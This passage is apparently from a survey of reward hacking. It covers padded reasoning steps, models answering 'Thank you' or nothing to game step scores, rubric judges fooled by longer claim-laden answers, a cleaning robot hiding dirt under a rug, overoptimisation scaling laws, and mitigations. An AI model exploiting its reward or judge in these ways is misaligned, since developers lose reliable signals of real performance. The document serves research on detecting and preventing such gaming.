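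The prover has to differ from the model. Ordinary training already works out the model's own advantages from the final answers, so adding them again changes nothing. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can solve the problem from almost any step, which leaves every step showing zero progress.

One convenient prover is the model itself with K attempts at each problem. It succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K, where Q is the model's chance of success in one attempt. If a step raises Q from 0.1 to 0.3, its progress is 0.2 with one attempt. With four attempts, the chance of success rises from 0.34 to 0.76, so the progress is 0.42. With 32 attempts, the chance rises from 0.97 to nearly 1, so the progress is only 0.03. In tests on MATH with the smallest of Google's Gemma models, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

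Searching through partial solutions with step scores of this kind was over 8% more accurate than ranking complete solutions with an outcome model. Using the scores in training raised accuracy by more than 7% over rewarding the outcome alone, and the model needed about a sixth as much data to get there. The gains appeared with models of two and nine billion parameters, and the smaller model was the better prover for both.

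Setlur and colleagues also tried using the prover's value as the reward instead of its progress. With strong provers, the trained model only rephrased the question. A strong prover might have a 90% chance of success before and after each rephrasing, so each repetition would earn a reward of 0.9 based on value, instead of the 0 it would earn based on progress.

Progress is the same difference that potential-based shaping adds to the reward, with the prover's chance of success as the potential. These differences would cancel if they were added up over a complete solution. Setlur and colleagues avoid this by crediting each step with its own progress alone, so a good step keeps its credit even if the solution later fails. However, the potential theorem then no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same. A step that helps the prover but not the model still receives a bonus, so the theory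 guarantees less improvement when steps affect the two very differently.

### Padding

If the step score measures correctness, adding up the scores rewards longer solutions. If each step scores 0.8, a four-step solution scores 3.2, and a solution padded to ten steps scores 8. The extra steps don't have to help solve the problem, as long as they contain no mistakes.

Gao and colleagues observed this when they trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with a reward for the right answer plus the sum of the scores for each step. The solutions grew longer and the steps shorter, until some steps were a single word or an emoji. In one example, the opening steps scored above 0.9 and filler such as "nothing" scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Because even these low scores were positive, each filler step added to the return, which reached 146.42 for the whole response. In their main experiments, a right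 answer added 5 to the return, slightly less than 40 filler steps at 0.13 each would add.

They proposed two repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score r and removes anything above zero:

reward = min(r − η, 0)

With a threshold of 0.7, every step in both solutions above gets a reward of 0, so padding does not raise the total. A faulty step with a score of 0.3 gets −0.4.

The second repair, Delta, gives each step a reward equal to its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step gets nothing because the reward for the right answer already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. If four steps have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, their rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The model learns from the sum of rewards from each step onwards, and for the first three steps those sums equal their own scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The second step gets the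 largest reward because the third is bad, but its sum doesn't depend on the third step's score. Delta has the same effect as a discount factor of 0 for the step scores, while the reward for the right answer still counts towards every step.

| Reward in training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Right answer only | 30.6% |
| Right answer and summed step scores | 11.2% |
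| With Clip | 30.3% |
| With Delta | 30.7% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

After the first of five rounds, training on the summed scores had already made the model less accurate than it was before training, and its accuracy then fell further. The repairs prevented this damage. They improved on rewarding the right answer alone by less than one percentage point here, though the combination also improved nearly every measure on five other models. Penalising each step by a constant amount, an older remedy for excessive length, could still leave a repetitive solution with a higher return than a correct one.

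### Counting only the worst step

The labels in that experiment came from a program, so a poor reward model might have caused the failure. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the human labels of PRM800K, and it located the first error in a solution better than any earlier model on a standard benchmark. Using the sum of its scores as the reward still ruined the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after 25 updates. Planning steps got high scores and attempts to carry out the plan often got negative ones, so the language model learned to plan without ever solving the problem.

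Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with a minimum, on the grounds that a chain of reasoning is only as good as its weakest step. The return from step t of an n-step solution is

min(r_t, …, r_n)

up to and including the worst step, and 0 after it. The ten-step solution and the four-step solution now both score 0.8. If one step scores 0.1, so does the whole solution, and the blame falls on that step and on those that led to it.

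With this change, training on step scores alone raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 39.5% to about the level that answer checking reached, and it needed roughly 30% as many updates. (Cheng and colleagues give 49.3% for step scores and 48.3% for answer checking, but the five results listed for step scores also average 48.3%.)

After 270 updates, however, accuracy fell sharply while the step scores kept rising. The model had begun to respond to problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model reads from left to right and scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these harmless openings high scores. Basing credit on the minimum step score probably encourages this too. Adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, which removes the incentive to pad a solution but rewards stopping early.

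Answer keys for a tenth of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised average accuracy across the five tests to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from one test, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, while the other four changed by about three points or less. Even with the keys, training could fail at some settings. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores for another model, it began to write long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates.

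Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran a similar test on two publicly available reward models. They trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a hard competition for school students, with step scores as the only reward. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1 while accuracy stayed below 4%. Low accuracy is expected from a model of that size, but a useful reward model should have given its solutions low scores. They attribute about 43% of the increase in reward to style.

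The two reward models failed in opposite ways. Skywork estimates the chance of success, and when the researchers used its score for the last step as the reward, the language model learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning. The other, from Alibaba's Qwen series, looks for the first error. When the researchers used its lowest step score, the language model avoided errors by writing very little. In a separate test, they attached solutions to the wrong questions. Skywork's scores typically fell by about 0.8, but Qwen's hardly changed.

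### Why DeepSeek gave up step rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model without expert labels on its reasoning steps. For the first version, R1-Zero, a program determined the reward by comparing final answers with a key or running the model's code against test cases. The model received a second, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

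DeepSeek had tried process reward models first and gives three reasons for dropping them. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning behaviour that scores well on the proxy and badly on the true objective, and retraining the reward model takes more computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek still considers these models good at ranking finished answers.

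DeepSeek gave no figures for its failed attempt and didn't say how it combined the step scores, so the attempt may have failed in the way that Clip, Delta and the minimum were designed to prevent. But Cheng and colleagues also found reward hacking in every run that relied on step scores alone, even with the minimum. The evidence supports DeepSeek's choice wherever a program can check the answer.

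A checker tests only the final answer, though. When Uesato and colleagues trained a model on final answers and showed it only a few written solutions, 19.8% of its correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Those errors matter to a student trying to learn from the explanation.

Many tasks have no checkable answer, and DeepSeek still used learned rewards for these. It trained the final R1 model on general requests with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 comparisons made by another of DeepSeek's language models. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates in the final stage, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. According to Gao and colleagues, Alibaba also used a learned reward to train its Qwen2.5-Math models, adding an outcome model's score to answer checking as reward shaping.

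### Tasks without an answer key

Step scores remain attractive in medicine, among other fields. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) uses them to choose among several machine-written notes of the same consultation, with domain experts guiding the design. In one example, a line describing an invented ibuprofen prescription scored 0.0067. The note also left out an MRI scan. Scores for existing lines cannot show that a line is missing, so the system scores completeness separately. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks biology laboratory protocols step by step, also judges the whole protocol separately.

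Another approach is to score the whole response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one particular question. An expert can write the rubric once, and a language model acting as judge can then apply it to any number of responses. If all the weights are positive, the reward is

weight of the criteria that the judge accepts / total weight

A medical rubric might give 5 points for advising the patient to see a doctor, 3 for naming the likely cause and 2 for mentioning a side effect. A response that does only the first two earns 8 of the 10 points, for a score of 0.8.

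In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such rewards remain during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific questions, with rubrics from an existing dataset. The judge was a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the judge's decisions but had no part in training.

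Every 25 updates, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to accept and measured the share, by weight, that the whole panel rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

Before training, only 10.3% of the weaker judge's decisions on medical criteria were wrong acceptances. The much higher share among new acceptances shows that training pushes a model toward responses that its judge wrongly accepts. Typically, the judge passed a response that met only half of a two-part criterion, credited a response with a claim it never made, or accepted something that was only on the same general topic as the criterion. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

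The model trained with the weaker judge also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its score peaked at 0.293 after 200 updates, and it had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The score of the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving and reached 0.316.

### When the rubric itself is incomplete

Even a perfect judge can apply only the criteria it has, so Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges to compare the model before and after training, both with and without the rubric. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the judge preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

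The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. Training raised the share of these criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%. Responses met more of them by getting longer and making more claims, and they became less accurate, relevant and concise. Suppose a rubric gives nine points for facts and one for conciseness. A short response with five of the facts earns six points, while a rambling one with seven of the facts earns seven, however many false statements it adds. Like the bicycle agent's reward, this rubric has no penalty.

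Safety criteria were just as easy to satisfy. A model can meet the requirement to recommend a doctor by adding the same sentence to every response, whether or not the patient needs a doctor.

This part of the evidence is less certain than the comparison of judges, because the link between presence criteria and lower quality is a correlation and every judge was a language model with its own biases. The panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with each other, but that check covered single criteria, not overall preferences.

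Researchers proposed several fixes in 2026. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each update, so that a fixed template is less likely to earn full marks. But if all criteria have equal weight and the same number are dropped each time, a response's average score is the same as with the full rubric. Any benefit must then come from how the variation affects training, and dropping criteria doesn't add any that the rubric lacks. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) checks criteria with fixed programs where possible, and for each remaining criterion shows the judge only the material needed to assess it. This gives the model fewer ways to influence the judge but again leaves the choice of criteria to the rubric's author.

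*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses on detection. It gives judges known biases to study how a model comes to exploit them, and adds an automatic detector that searches the training responses for such exploits.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper warning sign that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write responses, and measure how much less likely the model would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. This gap narrows as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. With the cheap judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's scores, while the reward kept rising until training ended. A developer could stop training when the gap stops narrowing. But the gap measures only how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric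 leaves something out.

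## Why a proxy that fits the expert's data can still fail

Many agents in the earlier sections failed even though their proxy matched the expert's feedback well. The reward functions learned from praise predicted praise, and Cheng and colleagues' reward model located errors better than any earlier one. Theory and experiments since the 1990s have shown why a good match isn't enough and when more feedback would help.

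### What a small error can cost

Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994), considered an agent whose values are nearly right. Suppose the learned values differ from Q*, the true state-action values under the best policy, by at most ε in every state and for every action. If the agent always takes the action with the highest learned value, its return falls short of the best possible return by at most

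2ε / (1 − γ)

Suppose the best action in some state is a, but the agent picks b because its learned value is at least as high. The true value of b is at most ε below its learned value, and the true value of a is at most ε above its learned value, so b is at most 2ε worse than a. The agent can lose up to that much at every step, for a discounted total of up to 2ε + γ2ε + γ²2ε + … = 2ε / (1 − γ).

With a maximum error of ε = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound on the loss is 10. In a task that gives a single reward of 1, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound gives no information. The bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only if the error is at most 0.0005 everywhere.

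Actual losses can come close to the bound. In the corridor, with a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.05 gives a bound of 1. The true values in cell 1 are 0.81 for moving right and 0.729 for moving left. If a network that has stopped learning outputs 0.76 and 0.779, each value is off by 0.05, but the agent keeps moving left into the wall forever and loses the whole 0.81.

Singh and Yee also warn that an agent can fail completely and still have a small loss. If the exit were 51 steps away, reaching it would be worth 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so an agent that never got there would lose almost nothing by this measure. But large errors can be harmless. PVP's cars drove well with labels that matched no true return.

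Expert data can't guarantee a small error everywhere. Singh and Yee point out that calculating ε, the largest error in any state, requires knowing the true values. They suggest estimating it from the largest change that one more bootstrapping update would make in any state, but an agent without a model of its environment can measure that change only in states it has visited. Overestimation tends to be worst for actions that nobody has tried.

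### Proxies that can reverse a preference

An agent doesn't need exact values if its proxy ranks policies in the right order. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy reward and a true reward as hackable over a given set of policies if they rank two policies in the set in opposite orders, so that one has the higher proxy return and the other has the higher true return. Optimising such a proxy can lead to reward hacking.

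Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each room is worth 1 to the owner, and the designer considers two proxies that leave rooms out:

| Behaviour | Owner's reward | Proxy for attic and bedroom | Proxy for attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the attic half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

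The proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning either of the other two rooms. The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom is safe as long as the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms. If the robot can choose at random, cleaning the attic half the time scores higher on this proxy than always cleaning the kitchen, but is worth less to the owner.

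Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and sets of policies that contain an open set. Such a set of policies includes at least one whose action probabilities can all change slightly, in any direction, without the policy leaving the set. If a proxy and a true reward are unhackable over the set, they rank all its policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same return. Multiplying the true reward by a positive number or adding a potential-based bonus preserves the ranking, but a proxy that ignores even one detail affecting the ranking is hackable.

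The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are the discounted numbers of times the policy takes each action in each state. If policies are points on a map, each reward defines a tilted plane above it, and the plane's height at a point is that policy's return. Unless the two planes slope in exactly the same direction, moving in some direction on the map increases the return under one reward and decreases it under the other.

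Ruling out bad policies doesn't help, because the theorem still applies to the set of all policies that are nearly optimal according to the proxy, and to the set of all policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. It applies because both sets leave room for small changes to a policy in every direction.

If the set of policies is finite, however, such as all the deterministic policies in a small environment or ten saved versions of a robot's controller, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and still separates some of the policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. It also shows that errors in a learned model of the environment can reverse preferences in the same way, and that there is no such guarantee for these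 errors even when the set of policies is finite.

The finite-set result shows that a safe proxy exists, but not that an expert's labels would produce it. It also doesn't cover ordinary training, which adjusts a network's weights continuously and can pass through any number of policies. Some infinite sets without an open subset allow a safe proxy and others don't, so the theorems don't establish whether a safe proxy exists for every network.

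A proxy can also be hackable without ever being hacked, because the definition counts every reversed pair, including pairs that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, so it hardly matters that its reward would rank that behaviour too low. They still consider learned rewards almost certainly hackable and advise designers to test the resulting policy before using it.

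*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition, taken from work on correlated proxies, under which a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true return than a reference policy. The bicycle-style bonus in the corridor is also hackable under this definition, because the agent that shuttles forever earns a true return of 0, while even a random walk reaches the exit.

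### One rarely visited state

Training usually reduces the average error over the data, and that average can be tiny even when one error is large. Low training error therefore does not guarantee low regret (the return lost compared with the best policy), as Lukas Fluri and colleagues point out in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024).

Suppose cell 2 of the corridor has a side door to a closet with no way out, so going through it is worth 0. The expert has labelled 1,000 actions, of which 999 are moves to the right and one is a step through the door. The network fits the moves to the right perfectly but gives the door a value of 1.5. Its average error is 1.5 / 1,000 = 0.0015, which looks very small next to true values of 0.81 to 1. But in cell 2 the agent compares 1.5 for the door with 0.9 for moving right, so it walks into the closet and gets 0.

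If an action makes up a share p of the data, an average error of e allows an error of up to e/p for that action. The door is tempting only if its error exceeds 0.9. With the average error still at 0.0015, its share of the data makes all the difference:

| Door's share of the labels | Largest possible error for the door | Could the agent choose the door? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5 | Yes |
| 1% | 0.15 | No |
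| 10% | 0.015 | No |

Ten labels at the door would therefore have been enough at this average error. A million labels in the original proportions would help only if they brought the average error below 0.0009.

Training also changes how often the agent meets the error. Going through the door made up one in 1,000 actions in the expert's data, but the trained agent does it every time it reaches cell 2. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that optimising a policy changes how often the agent meets each situation, so a learned reward that was accurate on its training data may still produce bad behaviour.

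For language models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that the accuracy of reward models on a standard test set was only weakly related to the regret of policies optimised against them. A developer who picks the most accurate reward model may therefore not get the best policy.

### How performance rises and then falls

An error like the one at the door can go unnoticed early in training and later dominate the agent's behavior. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an Atari example in which researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's reward from the model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed.

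In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. (This is not the Gao whose team studied padding.) Human labels would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human labeller. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of those labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its responses.

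They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the proxy's score decides which one to keep. To measure how far the responses had moved from those of the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. With d as its square root, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

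best-of-n: gold score = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses, and returns to its starting value when d is 5. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger d for the same improvement, so we can't use d to compare the two methods.

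The best-of-n formula, which the researchers chose using data for up to 1,000 responses, also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Above that number, more comparisons raised the gold score and weakened the decline. Training four times on the same comparisons did not help, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

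Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 2 points better. Optimisation raises the average true score half as much as the proxy score, but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

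Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation that requires no noise at all. Suppose a robot can do useful work, x, or work that merely looks useful, y. The true reward is x − 0.5y, the proxy is x + 0.5y, and x can't exceed 1. Following the steepest increase in the proxy, training raises y half as fast as x:

| Stage of training | x | y | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
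| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x reaches its limit | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Only y can still grow | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The proxy stayed the same throughout, but it was a good guide only until the robot had made all the improvements that raised both the proxy and the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common this is by generating small environments and mixing each true reward with another random reward to make proxies. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. That share depends on how they sampled the environments, and it excludes proxies that lowered the true reward from the start. The drops were smaller in short-sighted agents, which fits Knox and Stone's experience with praise.

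### Newer measurements

Some methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimisation in both kinds of training and in methods that only select among finished responses.

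*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether fresh labels solve the problem. In each of four rounds, the current language model answered 1,000 instructions, a gold model labelled pairs of its answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy and then a new policy. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive, although a little overoptimisation remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

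Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing gains of this kind. Under simplifying assumptions, their formula implies that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final score. The second round then adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how far labels can improve a model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach. This peak grew in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, plus a constant.

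√log M grows very slowly, rising from 2.53 to 3.55 as the number of comparisons M goes from 600 to 300,000. If the pattern continued, a second improvement of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

Their theory explains the slowness by treating the task as a search for the best of many random draws. Comparisons provide information only about the responses they include, so the learner can only assume that any other response is average. M comparisons include at most 2M responses, and the expected maximum of 2M normally distributed scores grows roughly as √(2 log 2M).

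The formula fitted the smallest proxy's results with an R² of 0.992, but plain log M did nearly as well, at 0.990. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The theory also assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, whereas real networks learn from similarities between responses. The slow growth is therefore better established than the exact formula, and nobody has yet tested either one with human labels or full reinforcement learning in this setup.

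### Two cleaners with the same score

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a simulated robot that has 40 steps to clean a room of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward counts the cells that a cheap sensor doesn't detect as dirty, and the true reward counts deliveries to the bin.

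| | Proxy alone | With penalty and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Final proxy reward | 23 | 23 |
| True reward | 0 | 2 |
| Times the robot covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

Anyone who saw only the proxy score would think the robots equally good. More readings from the same sensor wouldn't distinguish them, because the sensor gives the same reading for covered dirt and delivered dirt.

The second robot had several advantages. It was penalized for covering dirt and for ending an episode still holding dirt, half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, and it trained for 800 episodes instead of 500. We can't tell from the study which of these made the difference. Osei could also match the penalty exactly to the gap between the two rewards, because every piece of dirt that improves the proxy score ends up delivered, covered or still in the robot's hands. Few designers could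 do the same, because few know all the ways to cheat in advance.

Both robots learned in a single room layout, and the results come from one final run of each. They started from the same room and finished with equal scores, so their gains should be equal, but Osei lists gains of 2 and 3. Those figures imply that the second robot ended the run holding a piece of dirt, although the study describes it as free of such behaviour. The example illustrates how a proxy can hide a failure, but it is weak evidence that the remedy works.

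### Which failures more labels cure

A proxy and the true objective can come apart for four reasons, and extra labels don't help equally with all of them:

| Source of the divergence | Effect of more labels of the same kind |
|---|---|
| Missing coverage | Small, unless they reach the missing states |
| Expert error | Random mistakes average out; shared mistakes remain |
| Misread feedback | The wrong proxy becomes more precise |
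| Pressure from optimisation | The decline starts later |

When coverage is incomplete, where the labels fall matters more than how many there are. Wolf and colleagues tested a version that trained each new proxy only on the latest round of labels. Although each proxy had no more labels than the first, this version still did much better than the first round because the new labels covered what the current model was doing.

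Random expert errors are the easiest to correct. If a labeller makes independent errors on 30% of comparisons, a majority vote over three labels is wrong 22% of the time, and a vote over 25 labels about 2% of the time. In Aouad and colleagues' noisy experiments, 33.6% of the labels were wrong, but performance still improved with more comparisons in much the same way.

Combining labellers' votes can't correct a mistake that they all make. In a 2017 experiment, a robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and a ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. More judgments from the same camera angle would have reinforced the error, but a second camera could have exposed it.

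Misread feedback can do harm even when the expert is right and the data are unlimited. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example with three states. An agent in a waiting state has a small chance at each step, say 1%, of moving to a preparation state, which has a reward of −1. From there it can reach the goal, which has a reward of 20, before returning to the waiting state. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

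People value the preparation because it leads to the goal, so suppose the learned reward gives the preparation state +1 instead of −1. Staying there forever then earns 1 per step, while completing cycles earns only 21/102, or about 0.21, per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard method of learning from comparisons can produce this error. If people compare single steps from the same state and judge each step by the state it leads to, the method learns the value of each state, up to a constant. The agent then collects that value as a reward at every visit. The optimal advantage that Knox and colleagues studied is safer because it subtracts the value of the state the agent leaves. Provoked takeovers come from a similar confusion between a state's value with an expert available and its value without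 one. In both cases the designer has to change how the algorithm interprets the feedback.

Optimising harder against a proxy does not add errors to it, but makes the agent more likely to find those already there. According to Aouad and colleagues, the KL divergence that a proxy can support grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In best-of-n sampling, ten times as many labels therefore support a choice among roughly ten times as many responses. Optimising beyond that point risks making the results worse. Aouad and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, treat the gold model's judgments as the truth when plotting their curves, so their measurements would not show a mistake in those judgments.

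## General techniques for keeping a proxy close to the true objective

Many of the repairs described so far suit only one kind of feedback. Potential-based shaping and gradually withdrawing advice deal with bonuses, while takeover costs, bounded labels and separate critics limit what an agent can gain by provoking a rescue. The techniques in this section work with almost any proxy, whether a programmer wrote it or a network learned it. Each requires something, such as a policy that already behaves acceptably or an overseer who can judge a step before seeing its result.

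### Staying near known behaviour

A proxy usually looks sensible because it fits the behaviour its designer had in mind. Average speed, for example, measures traffic flow reasonably well when people drive normally. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a small number of self-driving cars in simulated traffic to raise the average speed. The cars blocked the highway's on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely.

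Under their looser definition of reward hacking, given in the previous section, a policy hacks the proxy if it earns less true reward than a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. The proxy can still be wrong by any amount in states the base policy never reaches.

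Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much a new policy improves on the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

Both gains are in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the new policy's visits depart from the base policy's. It is computed by dividing the new policy's share of visits to each state-action pair by the base policy's share, averaging this ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtracting 1.

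Suppose r is 0.8 and drivers under the base policy stop on a ramp in 1% of steps. If the new policy raises this to 2% and changes nothing else, χ² is 0.01, and any proxy gain above 0.06 standard deviations guarantees a true improvement. If the new policy raises it to 50% instead, χ² is about 24, and the proxy gain must exceed 2.95 standard deviations to guarantee a true improvement.

The agent therefore maximises its proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward times √(1 − r²). Large environments have too many states to count visits to each one, so a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the new policy's visits from the base policy's. The more confidently it attributes a step to the new policy, the more the algorithm deducts from the reward for that step. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy.

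Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it is usually the KL divergence between the new and base policies' action distributions. Small changes in actions can add up to large changes in where the agent ends up. Suppose the base policy has a 0.1% chance of going through a one-way door at each step, and the new policy has a 1% chance. The KL divergence per step is only 0.014, but after 100 steps the new policy has gone through the door in 63% of episodes, compared with 10% for the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulator of patients with diabetes. The proxy counted the cost of insulin, so a policy learned to give slightly less each time, and the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

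The KL divergence also rises slowly as very rare behaviour becomes more frequent. A step that has become 1,000 times as frequent counts as 6.9 in the average that defines the KL divergence, and as 999 in the one that defines the χ² divergence.

These are the true rewards in four environments, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

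| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Penalising visits did best in all four, and in the glucose simulator the penalty on actions allowed no improvement. But Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best weight for each method using the true reward, which a designer normally can't do. Their formula for λ doesn't avoid the problem, because it depends on r, and estimating r requires true rewards for at least a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

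A mediocre base policy also limits how much the agent can improve. In the pandemic simulator, the penalised policy improved only about a tenth as much as one trained on the true reward. The bound doesn't apply to a policy that takes an action the base policy never takes, even if that action is good.

For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalising actions is the same as penalising state visits, because the reply leads to no further states. The choice between χ² and KL made little difference in that setting. The score from a gold reward model was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 without a penalty. The difference between penalising actions and penalising visits should be larger for agents that use tools over many steps.

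### Several reward models instead of one

A penalty on new behaviour applies whether or not the proxy scores that behaviour correctly. An ensemble, a group of reward models trained for the same purpose, gives some indication of whether the score is correct. If models trained on the same labels disagree about a response, at least some of their scores must be unreliable.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores R₁ to R_k of k models. One can take the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

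R = mean(R₁, …, R_k) − λ · variance(R₁, …, R_k)

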